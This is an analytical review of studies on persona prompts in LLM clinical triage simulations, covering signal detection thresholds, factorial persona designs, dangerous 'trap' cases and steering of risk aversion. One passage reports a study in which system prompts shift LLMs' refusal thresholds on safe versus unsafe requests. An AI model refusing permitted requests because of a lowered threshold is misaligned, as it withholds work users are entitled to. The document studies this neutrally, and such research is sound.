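A lower $c$ means a model that is quicker to call an emergency. In the invented example below, the persona changes only the threshold.

| | Control | Emergency physician |
|---|---|---|
| Emergencies sent to emergency care | 65% | 85% |
| Routine patients kept out of it | 96% | 86% |
| Discrimination ($d'$) | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Threshold ($c$) | 0.66 | 0.01 |

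With the physician persona, accuracy rises by 20 points on the emergencies and falls by 10 on the routine patients, the pattern in *The Persona Paradox*. But the persona is no better than the control at telling the two groups apart.

Accuracy can improve while discrimination gets worse. *FearCaut-Qwen* (Zhou, 2026) had a model judge from photographs whether buildings were unsafe after an earthquake, then amplified a pattern of its internal activity associated with fear. The share of unsafe buildings it flagged rose from 27.0% to 75.7%. Discrimination fell from 1.52 to 1.03, and false alarms, calculated from the published values, rose from 0 to 10 among the 28 other buildings. Accuracy still rose from 58% to 71% because 37 of the 65 buildings were unsafe. If only one building in ten had been unsafe, the same change in rates would have lowered accuracy from 93% to 65%.

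System prompts also seem to act mainly on the threshold. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) tested 13 models on safe and unsafe requests under eight kinds of system prompt. After allowing for the other factors, the kind of prompt accounted for 29% of the remaining variation in the threshold for refusing and 8% of that in discrimination between safe and unsafe requests. The choice of model accounted for over 90% of each. The result is only suggestive for clinicians, because the prompts were instructions about what to prioritise rather than personas, and the three newest models were tested on only 28 to 30 requests each.

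The designer of a simulated clinic should want risk tolerance to change a nurse's threshold for calling an emergency. A bold nurse and a timid one with the same training should recognise emergencies equally well but differ in how readily they call them. Experience should mostly affect discrimination, or how well a nurse recognises an emergency. A study that reports only accuracy can't show whether a persona has changed the threshold or discrimination.

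### Whether a lower threshold explains the reversal

Checking this requires knowing how many patients in each set belonged in emergency care, which Abdullahi and colleagues don't report. They cite Fraser, Crossland and colleagues (2023), *Comparison of Diagnostic and Triage Accuracy*, for the routine cases, but that paper reports on 40 emergency patients and mentions the 201 primary-care patients only as an ongoing study.

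Still, the published results give some support to the threshold explanation. Medical roles raised risk propensity by up to 0.21 (in HuatuoGPT-7B). If nearly all the stroke patients belonged in emergency care, accuracy on that set nearly equals the share of patients sent there, and a persona could raise accuracy just by making the model send more patients.

HuatuoGPT-72B doesn't fit as well. With the plain physician persona, its ratio of over-triage to under-triage was 0.01, and its risk propensity must have been about 0.68 or 0.69. If every stroke patient was an emergency and no routine patient was, the model missed roughly 330 emergencies and over-triaged about three routine patients. If this persona made the model less accurate on routine cases, it did so through other mistakes, perhaps confusing patients who could stay at home with patients who needed an ordinary appointment. The accuracy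 score counts those mistakes, but they don't depend on the threshold for emergencies.

The two sets also differ in format. The stroke cases include vital signs and medical history from a hospital, while the routine cases are built around symptoms, and a persona might affect how a model handles one format and not the other. It would help to look within the stroke set, where some patients presumably had a migraine or another condition that resembles a stroke. If the physician persona sent more of the true strokes to emergency care without also sending more patients with these other conditions, that would be evidence that it helps the model tell them apart.

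These numbers aren't enough to choose between the two explanations. A lower threshold probably accounts for much of the reversal in some models, but it can't fully explain the reversal in all of them.

### Bold and cautious physicians

Abdullahi and colleagues found that two models sent more patients to emergency care with a cautious physician persona than with a bold one, as expected, while two others sent fewer.

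| Model | Sent to emergency care | Over-triage divided by under-triage |
|---|---|---|
| HuatuoGPT-72B | Cautious 0.72, bold 0.69 | Cautious 0.14, plain physician 0.01 |
| HuatuoGPT-7B | Cautious higher | Cautious above plain physician |
| HuatuoGPT-70B | Order not stated | Cautious above plain physician |
| MedGemma-27B | Bold 0.87, cautious 0.85 | Bold higher (0.73 against 0.53) |
| HuatuoGPT-8B | Bold slightly higher | Bold higher |

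The gaps are small but probably not due to chance. Three points is about 50 of the 1,667 patients, which would be significant under McNemar's test unless changing the adjective altered the decision for more than about 600 of them. The researchers applied the test to accuracy and consistency, but not to risk propensity. In MedGemma-27B and HuatuoGPT-8B, the adjectives have the opposite effect to the one a designer would intend.

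The meaning of the adjective may not matter much. In three of the five models, the bold and cautious physicians both sent more patients to emergency care than the physician with no adjective did. If the meaning drove the choices, the plain physician should fall between the other two. Perhaps any extra adjective has this effect, and a physician described as "tall" or "punctual" would have been a useful control.

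The word "bold" is also ambiguous. It could describe a physician who is comfortable sending people home, or one who acts decisively and calls the stroke team. TriageSim's risk tolerance attribute names the intended trait more directly, but it barely changed over-triage either.

A plain instruction may work better than an adjective. In the refusal experiment, Gupta and Tanwisuth found that all 13 models had a lower threshold for refusing when the prompt told them to refuse harmful requests than when it told them to answer where possible. The tasks are too different for a strict comparison, but a designer who wants a cautious nurse would do well to state what she should do when in doubt.

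Even where the personas ranked in the expected order, caution may not have added much safety. The cautious version of HuatuoGPT-72B sent nearly 60 more patients to emergency care than the plain physician did. If we again assume that all the stroke patients and none of the routine ones were emergencies, only about 18 of these extra patients were emergencies. The other 40 or so were routine patients, who make up just 12% of the cases, so the cautious persona sent about two patients to emergency care unnecessarily for every extra emergency it caught.

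### Why the error ratio misleads

The ratio of over-triage to under-triage errors is unstable when under-triage is rare. If a model over-triages 30 patients, the ratio is 10 when it under-triages three, 15 when it under-triages two, 30 when it under-triages one, and undefined when it under-triages none. A persona that corrected a single under-triage error could therefore appear to have doubled the model's caution. This is a problem for a safety measure because developers try hardest to eliminate under-triage, and the ratio becomes less meaningful as they succeed.

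A very small number of over-triage errors causes a similar problem at the low end of the scale. If the labels divide as assumed above, the 0.01 for HuatuoGPT-72B is based on about three patients, and three more would double it.

The ratio also depends on the mix of cases. With 1,466 emergencies and 201 routine patients, a model that got exactly 10% of each group wrong would be equally prone to under-triage and over-triage. It would still make 147 under-triage errors and 20 over-triage errors, giving a ratio of 0.14, which looks like a strong tendency to miss emergencies. The cautious HuatuoGPT-72B had the same ratio, so it may have been much better balanced than it appears.

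The ratio of over-triaged to under-triaged patients also doesn't show how many errors there are, since 40 and 20 give the same value as 4 and 2. Reporting the two rates separately avoids these problems. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026), which compares language models with physicians on whether patients need self-care, a visit or further tests, reports them as a harm rate and an overburden rate.

### What the judges and the clinicians preferred

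Abdullahi and colleagues also had three language models, GPT-5 and the two largest versions of HuatuoGPT, rank answers written under different personas without seeing the persona labels. The HuatuoGPT judges were ranking answers from their own family of models. This needn't favour any persona, because the same model wrote all the answers in each comparison, but it makes the panel less independent than it sounds.

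The judges hardly agreed on which persona was best in a given case, with a Cohen's kappa between 0 and 0.1. But averaged over many cases, they preferred the medical personas on the safety questions, rating them less harmful, more helpful and more accurate. Some categories were exceptions, such as health misinformation, where HuatuoGPT-72B scored 0.56 on safety without a persona and 0.55 as the emergency physician. The score averages 1 for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on. Four personas ranked at random would each score about 0.52, so both results are close to chance.

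The judges also often rated the cautious physician as safer than the bold one. The style was apparently visible in free text, even though it had no dependable effect on triage decisions in the same study. Anyone who checks a simulated nurse by reading her conversations could easily conclude that the persona works, even if it doesn't reliably change her decisions.

Three clinicians then compared pairs of answers, one from a medical persona and one from a control, without knowing which was which. Two were physicians with more than ten years of practice and one had recently graduated. All three co-authored the paper. They saw 50 pairs for the safety questions and 50 for the reasoning behind triage decisions.

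For each task, the researchers picked 50 pairs on which all three judges had agreed: 25 in which the judges preferred the medical persona and 25 in which they preferred the control. Choosing unanimous pairs meant that the clinicians didn't have to compare nearly identical answers, but their preferences apply to the clearest contrasts rather than to typical answers.

Because the judges had preferred the medical persona in half of the sampled pairs and the control in the other half, a clinician who always agreed with them would have chosen the medical persona 50% of the time. On the safety questions, the clinicians chose it in 77.5% of the judgements they made with at least 50% confidence. If those judgements were split evenly between the two halves of the sample, the clinicians must have disagreed with the judges at least 55% of the time on pairs where the judges had unanimously preferred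 the control. The result suggests that clinicians like the medical personas, and it is some evidence against relying on the language-model judges, although Abdullahi and colleagues take it as validating those judges on safety.

The clinicians' average agreement on safety was a kappa of 0.43, which is usually called moderate, but it was based on 16 answers. With that few answers, the margin of error for one pair of raters is roughly 0.5 in either direction, so their true kappa could be close to 0 or close to 1.

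The paper reports that the clinicians had low confidence in 95.9% of their responses on the quality of reasoning, too many to calculate a kappa. That would leave only six of the 149 responses with higher confidence. But the paper also reports that the clinicians preferred the medical persona in 59.2% of reasoning judgements made with at least 50% confidence, and that percentage requires at least 49 judgements. The 95.9% may instead be the share of cases on which at least one clinician was unsure, since 47 out of 49 gives the same figure. Either way, the clinicians' judgements can't show whether a persona improved the reasoning.

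### Newer and more general models

No one seems to have repeated this experiment on a current general-purpose model. The nearest test is *Role prompting modulates linguistic style but not clinical decision structure*, in which GPT-5 played surgeons, medical oncologists and radiation oncologists on a tumour board, the meeting where specialists agree on a cancer patient's treatment. Terms typical of the specialty appeared in 97–100% of the answers. The recommendations matched the real board's 78–87% of the time across the six prompt setups, and no difference between setups was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. These similar match rates don't prove that the roles made the same decisions, because two roles that each match the board for 80% of patients could disagree with each other about as many as 40% of them.

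Two other studies suggest that expert roles help on medical tasks, with a small benefit in the first and a larger one in the second. In *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026), adding an expert role raised the average score for answers to medical questions from 4.394 to 4.457, though the models did better without one in finance, law, science and technology. *Evaluating large language models for diagnostic reasoning from unstructured clinical narratives* used nearly the same one-sentence prompt as Abdullahi and colleagues, with roles rising from medical assistant to neurologist to expert in epilepsy. Performance rose with each step, by 13.68% in GPT-4 and 4.47% in Mixtral. Both models are old, and the expert's specialty matched the task exactly, whereas an emergency physician's specialty only partly matches a routine appointment.

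Personas that state a priority can produce clearer differences in behaviour in a newer model. In *Persona Routing Associated With Fewer Safety and Monotonicity Violations* (Harada, 2026), GPT-5.2 Pro broke safety rules in 8 of 56 runs as a hurried physician told to save resources, and in none as one told to put safety first.

A repeat of *The Persona Paradox* should also drop the requirement to answer with one letter, or at least test its effect. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) found that prompt design alone can shift measured triage accuracy by several points. In one part of that study, all 48 answers scored as under-triage were just one level short of emergency care. For a case of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, the models told the patient to check glucose and ketones at once, and to go to the emergency department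 if the readings were high or the patient couldn't take them. A cautious persona might well add such advice, which wouldn't appear in a one-letter answer.

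## Crossing time pressure with safety priority in emergency cases

In TriageSim, the cautious nurses may also have tended to be the strict ones, which makes it hard to separate the effects of the two attributes. *Decomposing Persona Prompts for Simulated Clinical Reasoning* (Harada, 2026) avoided this problem by splitting an emergency physician's persona into two settings, time pressure and safety priority, and running every combination on the same cases. The effects were much larger than TriageSim's, but the prompts came close to being direct instructions to behave that way.

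### Four personas from two settings

Harada used a factorial design, which varies two or more factors independently and tests every combination. The factors were time pressure (high or low) and priority (safety or efficiency), which makes four personas. Half of the runs had a hurried physician, and those runs were split equally between physicians who prioritized safety and physicians who prioritized efficiency. A difference between hurried and unhurried physicians therefore can't come from a difference in their priorities.

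Every run counts towards both comparisons. According to the *Consensus Statement for Protocols of Factorial Randomized Trials*, this lets a trial evaluate two treatments without a larger sample. The design can also reveal an interaction, where the effect of one factor depends on the level of the other.

Harada wrote 28 short emergency cases in Japanese, seven each for chest pain, abdominal pain, headache and breathlessness. GPT-5.2 Pro answered each case twice under each persona, for 224 runs. It had to fill in a fixed form with the five most likely diagnoses and their probabilities, its proposed tests and treatment, where the patient should go next, and advice for any patient it sent home. Each row of the table covers 56 runs.

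| Persona | Tests proposed | Diagnostic breadth (bits) | Patients sent home | Advice score (out of 5) | Dangerous errors | Correct first diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurried, safety | 3.38 | 2.00 | 8 | 4.5 | 0 | 56 |
| Hurried, efficiency | 1.95 | 1.66 | 10 | 2.6 | 8 | 50 |
| Unhurried, safety | 4.32 | 2.15 | 8 | 4.5 | 0 | 56 |
| Unhurried, efficiency | 3.00 | 1.91 | 10 | 2.6 | 0 | 52 |

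The table can show that hurried physicians propose fewer tests than unhurried ones, but because there was no control without a persona, it can't show whether hurry lowered the number or having plenty of time raised it.

### Fewer tests and narrower lists

Harada reports that time pressure cut the number of proposed tests by 1.05 and that safety priority added 1.32 (p < 0.001 for both). Judging by the table, each figure covers only half of the experiment. Time pressure cut 1.05 tests for efficient physicians (3.00 to 1.95) and 0.94 for safety-first ones. Safety priority added 1.32 tests for unhurried physicians (3.00 to 4.32) and 1.43 for hurried ones. The average effects are therefore a decrease of about 1.00 and an increase of about 1.38. The interaction, which is the difference between 1.43 and 1.32, is not statistically significant (p = 0.39), so the two effects are roughly additive.

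Harada counted at most five tests per plan so that wordy answers wouldn't inflate the total. The unhurried safety-first physician averaged 4.32, so at least 18 of its 56 runs must have reached that limit. Its real lead over the other personas is therefore probably larger than the table shows.

Diagnostic breadth measures how widely the physician spreads probability over the five diagnoses. Harada used Shannon entropy, where $p_i$ is the probability of diagnosis $i$:

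$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{5} p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Suppose the probabilities are 0.5, 0.2, 0.15, 0.1 and 0.05. The five terms are 0.50, 0.46, 0.41, 0.33 and 0.22, which add up to 1.92 bits. Five equally likely diagnoses would give the maximum of 2.32 bits, and complete certainty would give 0.

Diagnosis probabilities of 0.6, 0.2, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05 have an entropy of 1.67 bits, about the table's average for the hurried efficient physician. Probabilities of 0.4, 0.2, 0.15, 0.15 and 0.1 have an entropy of 2.15 bits, the average for the unhurried safety-first physician. The difference between these two extreme personas is about the same as between giving the leading diagnosis 60% and giving it 40%.

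The effects of time pressure and safety priority on the breadth of the list don't seem to be additive. Time pressure narrowed the list by 0.25 bits for efficient physicians and by 0.15 bits for safety-first ones. Harada reports no significant interaction (p = 0.15), but this 0.10-bit difference is about four standard errors, based on the published confidence intervals. Either the p-value or one of the averages must be wrong.

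Breadth is also not the same as quality, as Harada points out. The correct diagnosis was on the list in all 224 runs, so a broader list never caught anything that a narrower one had missed. The model also writes these probabilities itself, so they are a kind of stated confidence. A physician persona that sounds less sure will score as broader even if it would treat the patient the same way.

### Sending patients home

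Time pressure made no difference to how many patients went home. Safety-first physicians discharged 8 of 56 whether or not they were hurried, and efficient ones discharged 10 of 56. The priority setting hardly mattered either. In a second paper, from April 2026, Harada reports that the two hurried physicians disagreed about discharge in only 2 of 56 runs. Discharge seems to depend on the case rather than the persona, perhaps because only four or five of the 28 patients were well enough to leave.

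Time pressure didn't affect the advice to discharged patients either. Advice from safety-first physicians scored 4.5 out of 5 and advice from efficient ones scored 2.6, at both levels of time pressure. Under the scoring in the April paper, advice earns one point for naming one warning symptom or two points for naming two or more, plus one point each for urgent wording, a time limit and a place to go. "Come back if the pain gets worse" would score about 1, and "Go straight to the emergency department if you faint or the pain reaches your back in the next 24 hours" would score 5.

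These averages come from only 8 or 10 discharges per persona, so a real effect of half a point could have gone unnoticed. Still, a designer can't count on writing "busy" to produce a tired doctor who discharges people too readily and explains too little.

### The four trap cases

One case in each group of seven was a trap, in which an obvious and efficient action was dangerous unless something else happened first. In the chest pain trap, the patient might be having a heart attack, which doctors treat with aspirin or heparin to prevent clots. But the pain might also come from an aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the body's main artery, and these drugs could then make the bleeding worse. The physician should scan for a tear before giving them. A plan that included either drug counted as a dangerous error unless it ruled out a tear first or said the drugs had to wait.

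In the abdominal trap, a patient had a known aortic aneurysm that might be rupturing, and the error was giving anticoagulants. In the headache trap, a patient with suspected meningitis needed prompt antibiotics, and a brain scan before any lumbar puncture. In the breathlessness trap, a patient with a severe allergic reaction needed an adrenaline injection.

The hurried efficient physician made a dangerous error in all 8 of its trap runs. The other three personas made none in 24.

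It helps to test every combination because changing one setting at a time can miss a failure like this one. A developer who started with the unhurried safety-first physician would test a hurried safety-first physician and an unhurried efficient one, find no dangerous errors in either, and conclude that both changes were harmless. She would not test the hurried efficient physician, which failed every time.

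The number of tests may explain part of it. The scan that rules out a tear is more likely to fit in a plan with three tests than in one with only two. This explanation doesn't work for the allergic reaction, because adrenaline is quick and cheap, so neither hurry nor thrift is a reason to leave it out. Reading those two plans would show whether they really omitted it.

The eight errors come from four cases, each run twice, and repeating a case is weak evidence of how the persona would do on other cases. If each case counts once, the hurried efficient physician differs from any other persona on four cases, all in the same direction, but McNemar's exact test needs at least six to reach significance. The persona's overall error rate of 14.3% is equally uninformative, because it is the share of trap cases that Harada included (4 of 28). If 14 of the 28 cases had been traps, the same behaviour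 might have given an error rate of 50%.

Without a control, we also can't tell whether safety-first prompting prevented these errors, as Harada writes, or the hurried efficient persona caused them. If GPT-5.2 Pro avoids all four traps when it has no persona, then the hurried efficient persona caused them.

### When the patient gets worse

The April paper adds a test that doesn't require a full answer key. Harada wrote eight pairs of cases in which the second patient was a sicker version of the first, for example with shock or low blood oxygen. A sicker patient should never get a less urgent plan. With two runs per pair, each persona had 16 comparisons. The two efficient physicians each failed 10, and the two safety-first physicians failed none.

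Time pressure therefore made no difference on this test, although the trap errors occurred only when it was high. The unhurried efficient physician made no trap errors but failed this test as often as the hurried one. Because there were so few comparisons, the 95% confidence intervals for the failure rate are wide, at 39% to 82% for the efficient personas and 0 to 19% for the safety-first ones.

However, a comparison could also fail without a reversal, if the plan for the sicker patient left out a required action or fell below a minimum level of care that Harada had set. For example, if both patients go to an observation bed but the sicker one needed a monitored ward, the comparison counts as a failure even though the physician hasn't treated the sicker patient as less urgent. Harada says that most of the failures involved plans below the minimum. Many of them may therefore reflect a higher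 threshold for urgent care, which an efficient persona should have, rather than an inability to see that the patient had got worse.

Harada then simulated a rule for switching personas. The hurried efficient physician answers first, and the hurried safety-first one takes over if a red flag appears (a dangerous error or vague discharge advice). The rule switched in 12 of 56 runs and removed all eight dangerous errors, while the average number of tests rose only from 1.95 to 2.14. But it was certain to remove those errors, because the same errors that the study counts trigger the switch, and the second persona made none. A hospital couldn't copy the rule directly, because the error definitions were specific to the four trap cases. The drop from 10 failures to 2 on the worsening patients is better evidence, although Harada calculated both results from stored answers and never ran the switch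 live.

### One set of runs and one scorer

The April paper does not independently confirm the March one. Its figures for the four personas are the same, from the average numbers of tests to the eight dangerous errors, and new runs would almost certainly have changed some of them. The dates don't quite fit a single set of runs, because Harada posted a preprint of the April paper on 23 January 2026 and, according to the March paper, the model was in use on 26 January. Even so, the April paper's only new evidence about the personas is the eight pairs of worsening patients.

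Harada is the sole author of both papers and wrote the cases, the personas and the scoring rules. In March, Harada also graded the discharge advice and the severity of errors, with no second scorer. The April paper describes the scoring as automatic, using keyword rules that Harada wrote and no clinician checked. Two of the four trap rules refer to what a "LEAN plan" contains, and "lean" is the label for the efficient personas. This may be loose wording, but it suggests that Harada had a particular persona in mind when describing the error. Independent clinicians could grade the 32 trap plans in an afternoon without knowing which persona wrote each one.

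All the runs used one model through its ordinary chat interface, and each persona had only one wording, so the results may depend heavily on that wording. In *Simulating Lay Health-Seeking Behavior with LLM Personas and Illness Vignettes*, Harada (2026) rewrote patient personas from a paragraph into a list, and the chosen action differed in about 80% of comparisons, though some of that was ordinary variation between runs. Bai and colleagues checked their surgery simulation by repeating ten cases with reworded rules and, separately, with a second model making the decisions. The autocratic chair's effect on operating at once was 37 points originally, 50 with the new wording and 30 with the second model. The avoidant chair's was −57, −50 and −50.

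### Instruction or disposition

The main objection to Harada's results is that the prompts nearly describe the outcomes being measured. Harada counted tests and contraindicated treatments, and in English translation the hurried efficient physician "limits testing to high-yield items" while the hurried safety-first one "does not miss lethal differentials or contraindications". The March paper's summary of the personas also includes broadening the differential (the list of possible diagnoses) and explicit advice on when to return, both of which Harada scored. A model that simply followed its prompt would produce much of the table. The same objection applies to TriageSim, where the strict nurses checked more vital signs.

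The wording also confounds the two factors. According to that summary, the unhurried safety-first physician is told to be thorough and broaden the differential, but the hurried one is not. Some of the apparent effect of time pressure may therefore come from the extra instruction. A cleaner version would use one fixed sentence for "busy" and another for "safety-first", and combine them unchanged.

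Some results are harder to explain as the model following instructions. No prompt told it to give aspirin before looking for a tear, or to give a patient in shock too little care. The unhurried efficient physician avoided every trap, although its persona description does not mention contraindications. But the hurried efficient physician sent home no more patients than the unhurried one, even though the summary says it should consider discharge when reasonable.

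I think obedience is enough when a simulation's designer can list the behaviour she wants in advance. If a training corpus should include some physicians who order few tests, she can write that into the persona, and GPT-5.2 Pro will probably comply. It doesn't matter whether the model has anything like a thrifty temperament. But obedience isn't enough when the simulation is supposed to reveal something she didn't write, such as which mistakes physicians will make on a rushed night shift.

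One could tell the two apart by removing every word that names a measured action and seeing what remains. Bai and colleagues did this with their surgeons, whose trait-only personas contained no words such as "test", "operate", "family" or "delay".

| Behaviour | No persona | Rules of conduct | Traits only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autocratic chair: tests ordered | 2.8 | 0.7 | 2.4 |
| Autocratic chair: red flags not addressed | 50% | 72% | 50% |
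| Autocratic chair: plans with a fallback | 98% | 40% | 100% |
| Avoidant chair: tests ordered | 2.8 | 5.1 | 4.2 |
| Avoidant chair: family involved in the decision | 0% | 78% | 7.5% |

With the rules removed and only temperament left, the avoidant chair kept about 60% of its extra testing, but the autocratic chair kept only about 20% of its reduction in testing. The autocratic chair also no longer ignored red flags or dropped fallback plans, even though its description said it tended to stop weighing evidence after forming a view. Bai and colleagues suggest that alignment training, which teaches models to behave helpfully and safely, may suppress conduct that breaks clinical norms unless a prompt spells it out. If so, an emergency physician whose persona mentions only impatience should propose slightly fewer tests than usual and avoid all four traps. Checking this on Harada's 28 cases, with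 a no-persona control, would take 112 runs.

Another test is to move the persona to a different task. In *The Story Shapes the Agent*, Wang, Lester and Srivastava (2026) tested ten personas on three older models, using three games with the same possible moves but different stories: a disease outbreak, a computer fault and a jewel theft. The story explained 5 to 31 times as much of the variation in how agents gathered information as the persona did. The personas that behaved consistently across games mostly had descriptions that pointed to a particular action. One preferred learning through "conversation" and "discussion". When the researchers replaced those words with abstract ones, the correlation between its behaviour in different games fell from 0.22 to 0.01. For a second persona, it fell from 0.86 to 0.37.

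*LUDOBENCH* (2026) reports a similar result in the board game Ludo. A "greedy" persona with the concrete goal of advancing towards home had stronger effects than vaguer personas such as "aggressive". In situations where the model Haiku could have chosen safety, telling it to play safely raised how often it captured opponents' pieces from 66% to 88%.

If hurry were a disposition, it should also show up in a task with no tests to order. For example, the same simulated physician could write a handover note with and without time pressure, and a clinician could check whether the hurried version leaves out more.

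### Putting the time pressure in the scenario

Designers can also keep the persona fixed and change the situation. *Preventive Care Recommendations by Large Language Models* (Avnat, Yanko and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models a survey that 137 real primary-care physicians had answered in 2017. The models played 137 physicians with the same distributions of age, sex, years in practice, working hours and type of practice as the real group. For two patients, they rated how likely they were to discuss each of 12 or 13 preventive services, such as cancer screening or advice on diet. One version of the visit lasted 40 minutes, and the other left five minutes for prevention.

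In the short visit, the typical number of services that a respondent was likely to discuss fell from 11.5 to 4 for one patient and from 9 to 4 for the other. Real physicians narrowed their choices as well, which gives this result something that Harada's lacks, a comparison with people. It is also less open to the charge of obedience, because the prompt gave the length of the visit and left the models to work out what to drop. (The physicians' answers appeared in a journal in 2020, so the models may have seen them in training.)

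But the models had a much stricter constraint than "busy". Nobody can discuss 13 topics in five minutes, so even a model that had learned nothing about how hurried doctors behave would have to shorten the list. The physicians also disagreed with one another far more than the simulated physicians did. For the first patient's short visit, the standard deviation of the physicians' ratings on the five-point scale was 1.39, compared with a median of 0.55 across all the groups.

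An emergency version could put the same nurse persona in a waiting room with 3 patients or with 30, without specifying how many checks to make. If the nurse then checked fewer vital signs in the crowded room, the designer could compare the drop with records from real departments on quiet and busy days.

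## Choosing between answers labelled for risk aversion and rule-following

Comparing two personas shows whether they behave differently, but not whether either behaves as intended. A stricter test defines the intended behaviour in advance. Researchers write a triage dilemma with a fixed set of answers, label each answer as high or low on an attribute such as risk aversion, tell the model which level to aim for, and count how often it picks the matching answer. A setting that pushes the model the wrong way then scores worse than one that has no effect.

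### How the labelled scenarios work

For *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024), Hu, Ray and colleagues built 62 such scenarios with funding from DARPA, the US military's research agency. Each tests one of six attributes. Two of these, protocol focus and risk aversion, resemble settings in TriageSim. Protocol focus is the tendency to follow a rule whatever the circumstances, even when that wastes time or upsets people. Risk aversion is a preference for actions whose outcomes vary less, even if the expected result is somewhat worse. The other four are fairness, utilitarianism, moral desert (favouring patients who deserve it) and continuing care (staying with the patient one already has).

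Cognitive scientists wrote the scenarios, and each labelled the answers to their own. At least one other researcher reviewed the labels, which the team meant to be obvious to anyone who knew the definitions. Utilitarianism has 21 scenarios, but risk aversion has only eight and protocol focus only three.

Hu and colleagues steered a model with a paragraph in the system prompt that defined the attribute and described its high or low level. With high protocol focus, the model had to follow the rules even when the case seemed to call for an exception. With low protocol focus, it could break a rule that didn't seem to fit or would lead to a worse result. These paragraphs give instructions rather than describe a temperament. They also address the model as a "specialized algorithm", although the scenarios put it in the role of a medic.

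### Six casualties and one assistant

In the published example for risk aversion, six casualties reach a field hospital at once, and the model has one inexperienced assistant. It can treat all six together with the assistant, giving each patient a moderate chance of survival. Or it can treat three itself, giving them a high chance, and leave the other three to the assistant with a low chance. Hu and colleagues label the second answer risk-averse.

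Many people would probably guess the opposite, because the second answer comes close to giving up on three patients. The label does make sense if the outcome is the total number of survivors. Suppose the moderate chance is 60%, the high chance 90% and the low chance 30%. Both plans then save 3.6 patients on average. If the patients' fates are independent, the variance in the number of survivors is

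$$6(0.6)(0.4) = 1.44 \quad \text{for treating all six together,}$$

$$3(0.9)(0.1) + 3(0.3)(0.7) = 0.90 \quad \text{for splitting them.}$$

Splitting the patients reduces the standard deviation from 1.2 to 0.95, which makes the total slightly more predictable. This difference is subtle, although the label was supposed to be obvious, and the scenario doesn't give the percentages needed to calculate it.

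The steering prompt makes it harder. The high version instructs the model to seek less variable outcomes, keep varied options open and not commit to a single path. Treating all six patients together keeps options open, because the doctor can move between them as their needs change, so part of the high version favours the answer labelled low. The low version instructs the model to seek a "superior expected outcome" even if "the total expected value is lower", which is nearly contradictory.

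When steered towards high risk aversion, Llama 2 13B picked the answer labelled as risk-averse. Its explanation was that treating everyone together would probably lower overall survival because of errors and inadequate care. This argument concerns the average outcome, not how much outcomes vary, but the answer still counts as correct.

Risk aversion in this sense also differs from low risk tolerance in a triage nurse, which is a fear of missing a serious illness. With a single patient, the two usually lead to the same choice. A man with chest pain might be fine or die if he is sent home, and keeping him for tests narrows that range of outcomes. The two lead to different choices when helping one patient means doing less for another. A nurse who fears missing a patient's decline would probably want to monitor all six casualties, which counts as low risk aversion here.

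Protocol focus is much closer to guideline adherence. A scenario in which a rule conflicts with the circumstances is, if anything, a better test of adherence than TriageSim's count of vital-sign checks, because strict and lax nurses should differ most when the rule looks wrong.

### High targets and low targets

A model given no target gives the same answers whichever label counts as correct. If it picks the high answer 60% of the time, it scores 60% against the high target and 40% against the low one. The effect of giving a target is therefore how much more often a model picks the high answer when told to aim high than when told to aim low. With two answers per scenario, this difference in percentage points is the sum of the two accuracies minus 100.

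Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on newer models in *DecisionFlow*. They revised the original scenarios, which they say contained frequent alignment errors (presumably wrong labels). They then had GPT-4o write ten variants of each and kept the best 200 after checking them by hand. The first three rows of the table use the original 62 scenarios, and the others use the 200. The table pools all six attributes, and a few scenarios have more than two answers, so the gaps are approximate.

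| Model and steering | Picks high answer when told high | Picks high answer when told low | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B, prompt | 58.3% | 61.4% | −3.1 |
| Mistral 7B, prompt | 73.0% | 35.8% | 37.2 |
| Llama 2 13B, prompt | 79.6% | 23.9% | 55.7 |
| GPT-4o, no target | 85.5% | 85.5% | 0 |
| GPT-4o, level named | 88.0% | 78.0% | 10.0 |
| GPT-4o, level explained, with reasoning | 87.0% | 50.5% | 36.5 |
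| GPT-4o, DecisionFlow method | 90.5% | 32.0% | 58.5 |

GPT-4o strongly favours the high answers by default, so steering fails at the low end. (The paper gives the same figures for this default as for GPT-4 with steering, so one entry may be a mistake.) The plainest prompt seems only to have named the level and attribute, as in "high risk aversion", and it moved GPT-4o by just 10 points. Explaining the attribute and asking for step-by-step reasoning moved it by 36.5. This difference matters for personas written as lists of attributes and levels, because they look more like the plain prompt.

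The DecisionFlow method has the model list the facts about each option, rate each fact's relevance to the target from 0 to 1, discard those rated below 0.3, and choose the option with the highest total. Most of the gain is for low targets, where accuracy reaches 68%. That accuracy depends heavily on the cutoff, falling to 30.5% with a cutoff of 0.1 and 37.5% with 0.5. If Chen and colleagues chose 0.3 by looking at the same 200 scenarios, the 68% is probably too high.

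Hu and colleagues improved on their prompts with a voting scheme that takes five answers under the high prompt and five under the low prompt, then subtracts one set of votes from the other. Suppose a model picks the risk-averse answer four times out of five under the high prompt and three times under the low prompt. The low prompt alone would usually give the wrong answer. After subtraction, the risk-averse answer wins for the high target and loses for the low one, so both count as correct. Llama 2 13B reached 83.0% and 86.4% this way. Taking five votes from one prompt without subtracting didn't help. The scheme is a sensible way to control a decision tool, but it is weak evidence about personas, because a simulated nurse with a low setting answers only from her own prompt.

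### Protocol focus is easier to steer than risk aversion

*ALIGN* (Ravichandran, Joy and colleagues, 2025) reports results for each attribute separately, using the original scenarios and similar prompts. Its scores average the results for the high and low targets, so a model that ignores its target gets 50%. Doubling the distance from 50% gives the net share of scenarios in which the model switched its answer as intended.

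| Model | Protocol focus (3 scenarios) | Risk aversion (8 scenarios) |
|---|---|---|
| Any model, no target | 50% | 50% |
| Mistral 7B | 83.3% (net 2 switched) | 56.3% (net 1 switched) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.7% (net 1) | 50.0% (net 0) |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 83.3% (net 2) | 87.5% (net 6) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 83.3% (net 2) | 62.5% (net 2) |

Risk aversion is clearly harder to steer than protocol focus in three of the four models. In Llama 3.1 8B, the risk-aversion setting either did nothing or backfired as often as it worked. Model size doesn't explain the pattern, because Qwen did far better than a Llama model twice as large. Hu and colleagues also found protocol focus among the easiest attributes to steer and risk aversion among the hardest, though fairness ranks last in an appendix to their paper.

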